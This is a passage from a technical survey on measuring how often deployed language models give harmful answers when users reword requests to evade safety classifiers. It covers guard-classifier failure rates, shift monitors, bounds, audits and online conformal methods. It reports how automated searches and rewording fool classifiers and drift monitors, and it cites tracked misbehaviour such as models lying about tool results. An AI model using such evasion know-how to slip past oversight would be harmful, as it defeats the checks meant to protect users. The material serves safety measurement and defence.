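The 30% in the example is invented, but measured falls in accuracy are often large. To create a hard case for an algorithm that queries labels, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, trained a small classifier on ordinary prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, and tested it on adversarially rewritten ones. Its accuracy was 0.785 on 8,584 ordinary prompts and 0.591 on 6,404 rewritten ones. The classifier chose among 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. Confusing two kinds of risk counted as an error even though either label would have flagged the prompt, so the fall in accuracy is not a fall in sensitivity as defined here. The classifier's training data also contained no rewritten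 prompts, whereas a commercial classifier's probably would.

*Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measurement. On 1,699 test prompts from the same dataset, a compressed version of Llama Guard 3 caught 78.7% of harmful prompts with ordinary wording and 51.3% of those with adversarial wording. If an evaluator calibrated on the ordinary prompts, but every harmful request in deployment resembled the adversarial ones, the estimated prevalence would be about 64% of the true value.

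The false-positive rate also rose. The reported precision figures imply that Llama Guard wrongly flagged about 2.5% of ordinary benign prompts and 7% of benign prompts written in an adversarial style. Real traffic includes benign prompts in this style, and the extra false alarms on them can hide a loss of sensitivity. At a prevalence of 2%, if about an eighth of benign traffic were written this way, the extra false alarms would offset the drop in detected harmful prompts, and the flagged share would stay the same.

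Lin, You and colleagues then trained the classifier to write an analysis of each prompt before classifying it. It now caught 92.1% of adversarial harmful prompts, but the precision figures imply that it also flagged about 28% of adversarial-style benign prompts, compared with 3% of ordinary benign ones. This may be a good trade for a filter, but it is a bad one for estimating prevalence, because the estimate is most sensitive to the false-positive rate, which now depends heavily on how users word harmless prompts.

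*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) tested prevalence estimators on data in which the relationship between features and classes had changed. Every method became less accurate as the change grew, and the direction of the change determined whether they estimated too high or too low. The paper warns that a real change in prevalence can partly offset a method's bias and make a poor method look accurate. In the running example, a rise in the false-positive rate from 2% to 2.6% would bring the flagged share back to 3.76% and the estimated prevalence back to the correct 2%. The estimated harm rate would still be 0.20% when the true rate was 0.55%.

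The size of the fall also varies between classifiers. All ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, dropped from 91.0% to 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Part of a drop like this can come from prevalence alone, because about 93% of the new prompts called for a refusal, compared with roughly 60% of the public ones. A classifier that catches 20% of harmful prompts and passes 98% of benign ones would score about 50% on the public set and 25% on the new one. But prevalence alone can't explain Qwen3Guard's drop. It must have caught over 80% of the harmful public prompts, even if it got every benign one right, but it caught at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

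Ordinary drift is much milder. Over nine months, the miss rate of the fixed detector tested by Piet and colleagues rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so by the end it would have underestimated prevalence by only about 5%. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels nearly removed the problem. Over the whole period, the retrained version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 95.8% for the fixed one. But self-labelling works only if new wordings resemble old ones. The retrained detector caught just 9% and 12% of two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from the training data.

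### How far the model's answers move

The detector missed about nine in ten of those automatically generated prompts, and Mistral-7B, the open model that Piet and colleagues used, gave harmful responses to 77% and 74% of them. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023 with weak safeguards, and the rates for current models are probably much lower.

Rewording can change the answers even when nobody is trying to get around anything. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, then estimated how likely several open models were to answer each version harmfully. These probabilities can be far too small to measure by asking repeatedly, so they used importance sampling:

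1. Alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that answers harmfully much more often.
2. Sample responses from the unsafe version and grade them.
3. Weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and average over all the samples.

The average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm probability for that query if the grader labels responses correctly. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

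In extreme cases, paraphrasing raised the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Llama-3.1-8B's probability was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 paraphrases. For Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Even if Llama had answered the other 24 paraphrases safely every time, its average over all 25 would have been above 1%, nearly 100,000 times the figure for the original wording. Someone who tries several wordings and keeps the one that works will face a harm probability closer to the maximum than to the average.

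A test set with one wording per query can therefore give a very poor estimate of h₁ when the same queries are reworded. Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the risk over many wordings, and found that results on 30% of their paraphrases were good predictors of the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so both parts came from the same distribution. The experiment does not show that paraphrases from one source can predict the effect of rewording by people with a different aim.

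### Two worlds with the same traffic

An evaluator might hope to notice rewording in the unlabelled traffic and correct for it. The flagged share can't reveal it. Consider two possible worlds:

| | Fewer harmful requests | Better-hidden harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 1.32% | 2% |
| Share of harmful requests reworded | None | Half |
| Average sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Flagged share | 3.16% | 3.16% |
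| Harm rate | 0.16% | 0.55% |

The flagged share is the same in both worlds, so if requests are independent, the number of flags in a sample has the same distribution in both. Any test that uses only the flags will therefore reject equally often in both worlds, which means that a test that is usually right in one must usually be wrong in the other, at every sample size.

If the false-positive rate stays at 2%, a flagged share of 3.16% fits any combination of prevalence and average sensitivity in which prevalence × (average sensitivity − 2%) equals 1.16%. For example, the prevalence could be 4% with a sensitivity of 31%, or 10% with a sensitivity of about 14%.

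The argument also holds for the full text of each request, which the evaluator has along with the flags. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 requests use a style that doesn't occur in the test set. The harm rate is about 0.15% if these requests are harmless and about 0.55% if they are the 1,000 reworded requests from the example. The traffic is word for word the same in both cases, so any statistic computed from it is too. The labelled test requests don't help because none of them resemble the new ones. A person could often tell the two cases apart by reading the requests and the model's answers, but that would mean labelling them.

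In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for prediction sets. They construct two deployment distributions with identical unlabelled data, in which one region of inputs belongs to a given class in one distribution and not in the other. Any method without deployment labels that reaches its coverage target for every class in both distributions must give needlessly large prediction sets in one of them. This holds even if the method is randomized and has unlimited unlabelled data. The same reasoning applies to a harm rate. A 95% interval that is valid in both distributions must contain each distribution's harm rate at least 95% of the time. At least 90% of the time, it must therefore contain both rates and be at least as wide as the gap between them, however much unlabelled traffic the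 evaluator collects.

The result is consistent with the guarantees in earlier sections because the label shift assumption rules out reworded requests. Han and colleagues point out that such assumptions work by excluding most possible worlds before anyone looks at the data.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) considers an evaluator who has labelled examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. If the distribution within each class can change freely, any prevalence of the labelled class below the true one fits the mixture equally well, because the surplus examples can be counted as unusual members of the other class. If the labelled class is harmful requests, the surplus would be counted as benign.

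Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment from labelled test data and unlabelled deployment data only if the assumptions about the shift determine the probability of each label given the input.

One practical method predicts a classifier's accuracy from the share of deployment inputs on which its confidence exceeds a threshold set on test data. In experiments with images and text, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Its developers state that it must fail on some shifts. Successful rewording would be one of them, because a harmful request that the classifier confidently scored as safe would raise the predicted accuracy.

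### Extra categories and second classifiers

More detailed outputs can sometimes separate the two worlds. Suppose the request classifier also puts 8% of harmful and 3% of benign test requests in a "borderline" category. If nobody had reworded anything, a flagged share of 3.16% would imply a borderline share of 3.07%. If half of the reworded requests end up as borderline, the actual borderline share is 3.52%. No mixture of the two test classes could produce both 3.16% flagged and 3.52% borderline, so the evaluator would know that something had changed.

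The signal is weak, however. With 1,000 benign test requests, the 3% estimate has a standard error of 0.54 points, which is larger than the 0.45-point excess. The evaluator would need many more benign test requests to be sure of the excess.

Rewording can also leave no signal at all. Suppose the classifier flags 30% of reworded requests, calls 4.6% borderline and passes the remaining 65.4%. It would give the same proportions for a mix of 32% ordinary harmful requests and 68% benign ones. As in the earlier example with continuous scores, the mixture then fits perfectly, here with an estimated prevalence of 1.32%, and no test on the three categories can detect the problem. Splitting harmful requests by topic has the same limit. If the classifier can distinguish reworded requests from the other classes, adding them to the test set as a separate class would correct for those particular wordings,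 but not for new ones.

A second classifier can help detect the problem if it makes different mistakes. Suppose it has the same error rates on the test set but catches 80% of the reworded requests instead of 30%. It flags 3.66% of traffic, which implies a prevalence of 1.9%, while the original classifier implies 1.3%. Under label shift, the two estimates should agree up to sampling error. With 1,000 benign test requests, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the gap could be chance. With 100,000, the gap would be clearly larger than sampling error.

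Even a clear gap between the two estimates doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The evaluator would see the same two flagged shares if the true prevalence were 1.3% and the second classifier's false-positive rate had risen from 2% to 2.5%. The estimates can also agree and both be wrong, since two classifiers trained on similar data may well miss the same requests. No request classifier measures h₁′, which causes most of the error in the running example.

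Leong tested using a second classifier to detect 49 prompts that an automated search had altered until a fine-tuned classifier based on DeBERTa, a small language model, scored them as safe. The method flagged a prompt when the two classifiers' scores differed by more than they did on 95% of unaltered inputs. It caught 37 of the 49 prompts (76%) with Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier and 46 (94%) with the best alternative.

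At these rates, most alarms would be false when reworded requests are rare. In the running example, 700 of the 100,000 requests are reworded ones that the classifier misses. An alarm that catches 76% of them and goes off on 5% of everything else would find about 530 and add nearly 5,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in ten would be real. Leong got better results with a simpler alarm rule and the general-purpose model GPT-4o mini as the second classifier. This setup flagged 84% of the altered prompts and 0.7% of 1,000 benign ones. At those rates, almost half of the alarms in the running example would be real.

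An attacker who knows about the second classifier can also target both at once. When Leong's search did this with two closely related classifiers, both scored the prompt as safe in 6 of the 13 cases where both had originally scored it as unsafe.

Piet and colleagues built a detector that depends less on wording. It starts from prompts that led to harmful responses, replaces the request inside each prompt with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers those too. It caught 40% and 59% of the two kinds of attack, compared with 9% and 12% for their retrained detector. It did worse than the retrained detector on familiar jailbreaks, and it misses attempts that fail, so its count of flagged prompts doesn't measure prevalence either.

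### Detecting a change in wording

Leong's main experiment tested whether a monitor can detect a shift as it happens. The monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ too much. Each test stream had 500 benign prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections, including paraphrased harmful prompts and real jailbreaks. The five collections, four classifiers, two window sizes and 20 random seeds gave 800 runs. In 694 of them (86.8%), the monitor raised its first alarm after the switch and raised none on a matching stream with no switch. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, and the monitor missed no shifts.

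This is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect rewording, because the stream switches from all benign prompts to mostly harmful ones at the same moment that the wording changes. Leong acknowledges that any classifier that can still tell harmful prompts from benign ones would show a change in its scores. A test of rewording would keep the share of harmful prompts fixed and change only the wording.

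In a smaller experiment that comes closer to the adversarial case, Leong streamed 22 prompts that the automated search had altered to fool the DeBERTa classifier. The monitor on that classifier's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the altered prompts scored about 0.01, like benign ones. Llama Guard gave the altered prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for benign prompts, yet its monitor raised an alarm in only 14 of 40 runs. These counts are only a rough guide, because all the runs reused the same prompts and the software had cut off the altered part of four of them.

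Small shares of shifted traffic are harder to detect. In a simulation, Leong's monitor needed shifted prompts to make up at least 20% of the stream to detect them 80% of the time. Methods that add up small deviations over a long period needed only 4%, after roughly 930 requests. Reworded requests make up 1% of traffic in the running example, which is below both thresholds. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when Leong added code, creative writing and other ordinary material to the benign stream. Recalibrating it on the more varied traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

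Comparing whole months of traffic is much more powerful. With 100,000 requests in each month, a fall in the flagged share from 3.76% to 3.16% is more than seven standard errors, so the two-sample test described earlier would almost certainly detect it. But an evaluator who trusts the classifier would conclude that fewer people were making harmful requests.

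## Bounds and labelled audits that allow for rewording

When people reword harmful requests, the classifier's sensitivity and the model's conditional harm rate can both differ from the values measured in the test. An evaluator can use sensitivity analysis, which means setting limits on how bad each could be and working out what those limits imply. The evaluator can also label a sample of live traffic to replace the limits with measurements.

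### Limits in place of exact stability

Suppose the classifier catches at least a share s_min of all harmful requests in deployment, and the model answers at most a share h_max of them harmfully. If the false-positive rate f and the benign harm rate h₀ still hold, then

π ≤ π_max = (a − f)/(s_min − f)
H_Q ≤ π_max h_max + (1 − π_max)h₀.

In the example where people reword half of the harmful requests, the classifier flags 3.16% of traffic. With limits of 50% for sensitivity and 40% for harmful answers, prevalence is at most 1.16/48, or 2.4%, and the harm rate is at most about 1.1%. The true values, 2% and 0.55%, are within these limits. Other limits give very different results:

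| Lowest sensitivity | Highest prevalence | Harm rate if h₁ ≤ 10% | Harm rate if h₁ ≤ 40% | Harm rate with no limit on h₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 1.7% | 0.27% | 0.78% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 0.34% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 4.1% | 0.51% | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 5.9% | 14.6% |

These figures ignore sampling error. With the 99% intervals used earlier for the flagged share, the false-positive rate and h₀, the 1.1% limit rises to 2.6%. Ten times as many benign test requests would lower it to about 1.6%. More test data helps here because this limit, unlike the five-count interval, remains valid under rewording if the assumed limits are right.

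*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) used the same logic early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody knew how sensitive the tests were. It assumed a sensitivity between 70% and 95%, based on the medical literature. The bounds hold even if sensitivity varies with prevalence or with who got tested, as long as it stays within that range.

Stoye also explains why it is better to assume limits on the sensitivity than on the share of negative results that are wrong. A limit on wrong negatives is partly an assumption about prevalence itself. In the example, an evaluator who assumed only that at most 5% of unflagged requests are harmful could not get an upper limit on prevalence below 4.8%, even with perfect data on the flags.

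Traffic that nobody can inspect widens the bounds too. In Stoye's data, most people had not been tested, and without further assumptions all of them might have been infected. Similarly, if 5% of requests come through a channel that keeps no logs, the upper limit on prevalence rises from 2.4% to 7.3%. Stoye narrows the bounds by assuming that infected people were at least as likely as others to get tested. The equivalent assumption for requests is doubtful because people with harmful aims may prefer a channel without logs.

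An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to one limit can report the point at which a conclusion fails. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) does this for medical trials by calculating the smallest shift that could overturn a finding. In the example, if h₁ is at most 40%, the claim that the harm rate is below 1% holds as long as the classifier catches at least 53% of harmful requests. Readers can then judge whether a catch rate that high is plausible.

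### What red-teaming can justify

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful responses, can help set such limits. Testers can reword harmful requests, then measure how many the classifier catches and how many the model answers. These rates apply only to reworded requests, while s_min applies to all harmful requests. If the classifier catches 90% of ordinary harmful requests and 30% of reworded ones, its average sensitivity is at least 50% only if no more than two thirds of harmful requests are reworded. An evaluator who doesn't know that share should set s_min to 30%, which raises the upper limit on the harm rate from 1.1% to 1.8%.

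The limits are wrong if users find better wordings than the testers did. Testers have limited time, but users can share a template that works, and it may then account for most harmful requests within days. An average over all the testers' attempts is also too optimistic, because users keep the attempts that succeed. For one kind of automatically generated attack, Piet and colleagues found rates of 9% for detection and 77% for harmful answers. With those rates as limits, the harm rate in the example could be as high as 13%.

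The false-positive rate can change as well. If the evaluator assumes only that it is between zero and its test value, every flag might be correct. The limits of 50% and 40% then allow a prevalence of 6.3% and a harm rate of 2.6%. Red-team results also go out of date when the developer updates the model or the classifier.

### Worst-case bounds over many distributions

More general methods limit the distance between two distributions instead of limiting particular error rates. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* does this for prediction sets. If the calibration cases and the new one are independent, coverage is at least

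1 − α − 2 Σᵢ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. The w̃ᵢ are weights that the evaluator fixes in advance, divided by their total plus one. If traffic drifts gradually, older cases should get smaller weights, because they are probably further from the new one. Very small weights make the sets wider, and if every weight is zero the sets contain every label.

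Suppose the evaluator calibrates on labelled traffic from the month before people started rewording. Wordings that did not exist that month now make up 1% of requests, so if nothing else has changed, the distance is 1%. Prediction sets with a 95% target then keep at least 93% coverage. The harm rate can rise by at most the distance, so if it was 0.2% before, it is now at most 1.2%. This bound is valid but loose, because it allows for a harmful response to every reworded request.

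The paper also proves a tighter bound that compares the distributions of the scores instead of the full data. This matters for text because two collections of long texts can be almost as far apart as possible while a classifier gives them nearly the same scores.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) guarantees coverage for every distribution within a chosen divergence of the calibration data. One such divergence, a version of chi-squared, is the average of ½(r − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where r is the new probability of an outcome divided by its old probability. The distributions whose divergence is at most ρ form a ball of radius ρ. The paper proves that the evaluator can cover the worst case within the ball by using an ordinary conformal threshold at a higher level. With a radius of 0.01, for example, a 95% target requires the threshold for about 97.3%.

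The same algebra gives an upper limit on a harm rate that was H before the shift:

H + √(2ρH(1 − H)).

With a starting rate of 0.2%, a radius of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.40%, and a radius of 0.01 gives 0.83%. The bound covers the true rate of 0.55% only if the radius is at least about 0.003, so the result depends largely on the choice of radius. Too large a radius makes the result useless. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows small changes to every case and large changes to a few. It notes that its worst-case threshold becomes trivial once the share of large changes reaches the permitted error, which is 5% for a 95% target.

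Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, point out that using a single ball for every kind of shift can be needlessly cautious. They use unlabelled data to find which inputs have become more common, and correct for that with weights. They use a ball only for changes in the probability of each label given the input, which unlabelled data can't show. But the weights can't correct for new wordings, because these have no finite weight.

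### Why unlabelled traffic cannot supply the radius

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests in an unfamiliar style, the texts are the same whether the requests are harmless or harmful. Any radius estimated from the texts alone would therefore be the same in both cases, even though the joint distribution of texts and labels is farther from the test distribution in one case than in the other.

For the same reason, Lou and Luo warn that the absence of an alarm from unlabelled data is not evidence of safety. *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences* (2026) makes a similar point about medical predictions at a new hospital. Its sensitivity parameter limits how much the odds of an outcome can change for a given patient, and nobody can estimate or test that parameter until the hospital has its own outcome data.

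Past labelled data can suggest a radius. Cauchois and colleagues search the calibration data for large regions where the prediction sets have poor coverage, then choose a radius that restores it. They describe this as a heuristic. It assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already present in the data, but people who reword requests are looking for wordings that the data doesn't contain.

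Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, use past errors more directly. They compare earlier estimates with labelled results from the same periods, subtract the average error from the new estimate, and widen its interval to account for the spread of the errors. Suppose past harm-rate estimates were too low by 0.05 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points between periods. If the new estimate is 0.16% with a standard error of 0.10 points, the adjusted upper limit is about 0.49%, still below the true 0.55% because the new attack is worse than any in the record. The method aims for coverage only on average over errors like those in the past, since guaranteed coverage may be impossible if the error can change arbitrarily.

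### Random audits of live traffic

An evaluator doesn't need any of these limits if they draw live requests at random from one period and have people judge the model's responses. If k of m responses are harmful, the Clopper–Pearson interval computed from k and m covers the harm rate in that period. Rewording can't bias the result, because the calculation doesn't use the classifier or the test set. The audit needs a random sample, accurate human labels and permission to read users' conversations. Its result applies only to the period sampled, so a new attack the following month would require a new audit.

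In the example, a random audit of 2,000 requests would find about 11 harmful responses, which gives an interval of 0.27% to 0.98%. About 85% of such audits would rule out the 0.16% the evaluator calculated from the test set, which also took 2,000 labelled requests. But the audit can't replace the test set, because it would contain only about 40 harmful requests.

### Choosing which requests to label

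Most labels in a random audit go to harmless exchanges. The evaluator can label suspicious ones more often and correct for this with inverse-probability weights. If exchange i has probability pᵢ of being labelled, and Zᵢ is 1 when its response is harmful, the estimated harm rate for N exchanges is

Ĥ = (1/N) Σ Zᵢ/pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the labelled exchanges. A harmful response that had a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten. The estimate is unbiased however poor the classifier is, provided that every exchange has some chance of selection.

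*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes a system of this kind for social media. The system can sample posts with probability proportional to their views times a model's score, with a minimum probability so that posts without a score can also be drawn.

Auditing only flagged requests would be a serious mistake. If flags and harmful responses are unrelated within each group of requests in the example, only 167 of the 548 harmful responses follow a flagged request. The audit would then put the harm rate at 0.17% of traffic and seem to confirm the evaluator's wrong estimate.

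The number of labels an audit needs depends on which flags the evaluator uses. The table shows how many labels the evaluator needs to estimate the harm rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, according to the large-sample formula and with the best split between flagged and unflagged exchanges. The grader is the one described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

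| Audit design | Share of labels spent on flagged exchanges | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple random sample | No separate quota | 5,200 |
| Split by the request classifier's flags | 10% | 4,400 |
| Split by the grader's flags on responses | 18% | 770 |

If each label takes three minutes, labelling the random sample takes about 260 hours and labelling the sample split by the grader's flags takes about 39. The request classifier saves little time because rewording has made its flags less informative.

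The figure of 770 labels is too low, however. About 635 of them go to responses that the grader did not flag, and around 70% of such audits would find no harm in that group. The large-sample interval then treats the group's harm rate as exactly zero. A finite-sample interval avoids this mistake but needs more labels. With 350 flagged and 1,650 unflagged responses labelled, a typical audit finds 174 harmful responses in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group, which gives an interval of 0.43% to 0.94%. The lower limit is much higher than the random audit's 0.27%, but the upper limit is barely below 0.98%, because it depends mainly on how many unflagged responses people have checked. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness when harm is rare.

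### Checking the results as labels arrive

An auditor who monitors traffic continuously will want to check the results before all the labels are in, but repeated checks make ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. If the auditor checks a 95% interval ten times as data accumulate, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 95%, all contain the true value, so the auditor can check after every label and stop at any time.

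One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible harm rate μ:

1. Start with one unit of imaginary money for each μ.
2. Before seeing each label, choose a stake λ from the earlier results, small enough that the money can't go negative.
3. Multiply the money by 1 + λ(Z − μ), where Z is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise.
4. Rule out every μ for which the money has ever reached 20.

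If μ is the true rate, each factor has an expected value of one, so the game is fair. The chance that the money ever grows twentyfold is then at most 5%. If the true rate is 0.55%, even an auditor using the best possible stakes would need about 1,500 random labels on average to rule out 0.2%. This assumes a fixed harm rate, so the auditor should first define the population, for example as one month's traffic, and then draw from it at random.

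*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combines this idea with automatic graders. Several language models judge every item, and people audit a sample of the items, chosen with probabilities that depend on earlier results. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed confidence sequences for auditors who sample suspicious transactions more often. Their method benefits greatly from good advance information about each transaction, and stops relying on it over time if it is unrelated to the errors. This is useful when requests are reworded, because a classifier's scores can become less informative without warning.

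The number of labels needed also depends on the method used to calculate the interval. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that a standard distribution-free bound needs 4,154 expert reviews, about one in eight records, to measure the share of wrong labels in a Kenyan dataset to within two percentage points. That margin is several times larger than the harm rates here. In a very large population, reducing the margin to 0.2 points would take about 100 times as many reviews, because the bound doesn't account for errors being rare. The binomial calculation above needed about 5,200 for the same 0.2-point margin.

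### Adjusting a threshold online

Online conformal methods do not estimate the harm rate. They keep adjusting a threshold so that its long-run error rate stays near a target, whatever happens to the traffic. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the best-known one, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), in 2021. After each prediction set, it updates the error level α_t that determines the next one:

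α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set more cautious. Once α_t falls below zero, the set contains every label and can't miss, so α_t rises again. Because α_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, the average error must stay close to α. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, state the bound for a starting level of α: after T steps, the average error differs from α by at most

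(max{α, 1 − α} + γ)/(Tγ).

With a 5% target, a step size of 0.02 and 10,000 steps, the bound is about half a percentage point. It requires no assumption about the requests, so it holds even if people reword them in response to the method's decisions.

However, ACI needs the true label after every prediction. Its guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so many errors can fall within a short attack. Rare harms cause a further problem. Suppose a developer uses the same update to control a response filter, with a target harm rate of 0.3% and the same step size. A single harmful response that gets through at the start pushes α_t below zero, and the filter then blocks everything for about 280 responses. With a smaller step, the filter would avoid this but react more slowly to a new attack.

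Skalse and colleagues developed online conformal prediction with queries (OCPQ) for cases where labels are expensive. At each step the method either makes a prediction or asks for the label, and it never learns whether its predictions were right. It works as follows for a stream of T requests:

1. With probability T^(−1/3), ask a person for the label and make no prediction.
2. Use that label to calculate how each of M possible thresholds would have performed, and scale the result up to make up for the steps without labels.
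3. At all other steps, pick a threshold at random, favouring those with the best estimated record.

Expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3),

where β is a setting that trades coverage against smaller sets. With 100,000 requests and 32 thresholds, the method asks for about 2,150 labels, but guaranteed coverage is 10 percentage points below β. Since β can't exceed 1, a 95% guarantee would take more than 800,000 requests, and at that setting the method has no incentive to keep its sets small. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing when to query from past results, instead of at a fixed rate, can't improve these guarantees in the worst case.

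Coverage was much better in practice. In their test on adversarially rewritten prompts from WildGuardMix, where the classifier's accuracy had dropped sharply, they set β to 0.75. With 64 thresholds, coverage was 72%, although the formula guarantees only about 48%. The average set contained 3 of the 14 classes. With 8 thresholds, coverage was 78%, but the average set grew to nearly 6. These coverage figures count every query as a miss. In a separate comparison, ACI produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but the gap was small considering that ACI saw every label and OCPQ only about 5%.

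OCPQ's guarantee assumes that the stream of requests is fixed in advance. Whoever chooses the stream may know the classifier and the algorithm, but can't react to what the method does. Real users who get blocked can reword the request and try again, which breaks this assumption. The queries are still useful because they form a random sample of the traffic. If the model also answers the queried requests and people grade the answers, the evaluator gets a random audit of the harm rate.

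Opoku and Banahene tested whether it helps to combine an online update with weights. Their method, PromptShift-CRC, gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one and relies on recent prompts when none are similar. They prove that the long-run bound above holds for any choice of weights, so only the update controls the average error.

In experiments on simulated streams with a 90% coverage target, a fixed threshold covered 33% of cases, while every method with the online update came within two percentage points of the target. Without the update, PromptShift-CRC's error rate just after a shift rose from 9.0% to 21.4%. The similarity weights made little difference. At equal strictness, PromptShift-CRC and ACI without the weights had average error rates after a shift within 0.55 percentage points of each other, both on the simulated streams and on real model outputs. PromptShift-CRC's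 main advantage was that nobody had to decide how much past data to use, a choice that could worsen ACI's results.

PromptShift-CRC also needs a risk score for every response. In one experiment an automatic toxicity classifier supplied the score, and a deployed system would probably also rely on an automatic grader. The guarantee then applies to the grader's scores. If people find wordings that lead to harmful responses the grader misses, the measured error rate will stay at its target while the true harm rate rises.

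## Testing predicted harm rates against real deployments

The methods so far correct for a test set with the wrong mix of requests. A developer with access to real traffic can instead draw a random sample of recent requests, have the new model answer them, and count the harmful responses. The sample contains harmful requests in their natural proportion and wording, so the developer needs neither a request classifier nor importance weights. If k of the n responses are harmful, the forecast harm rate is k/n. This forecast assumes that future requests will resemble recent ones and that the model will behave in the simulation as it does in the product.

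Williams and colleagues tested this approach at OpenAI by comparing such forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

### How the simulation works

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of tracked categories.
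4. Fix the automatic grader's instructions for each category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the model's real replies and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about a tool's results.

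The sample included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the developer interface (API), the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with a file attachment. The results therefore apply only to the sampled traffic, and harm may be more common in the channels left out.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the comparison won't reveal mistakes the grader makes in both samples. If half of its flags are wrong in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are twice the true rate.

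### Three preregistered hypotheses

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but no one on the team looked at the production results until the next day.

The data did not support the first hypothesis, that simulation would beat a naive forecast that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's (p = 0.66). Simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse. A few common kinds of misalignment dominated that average. Simulation correctly predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools, but badly underestimated the rate of fabricated facts. On the 11 categories of disallowed content, the two forecasts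 scored nearly the same.

The naive forecast was usually more accurate than simulation where the production rate changed little. Simulation had the smaller error in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more.

For the second hypothesis, the researchers compared simulation with forecasts based on OpenAI's challenging prompts, the deliberately difficult test described earlier. To make those forecasts, they fitted a line for each category relating the logarithms of past test results and past production rates, then used it to predict the new production rate. Simulation was more accurate in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompts forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

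The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. The audit of real conversations found none, which is consistent with the hypothesis. The threshold assumes that the audit would detect any behaviour that appears at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. Little evidence supports this assumption, because the audit's only known success was finding one fairly common behaviour retrospectively.

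### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 combinations of category and release, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the production rate. Forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation comes from differences between categories, since sexual content is always far more common than extremism.

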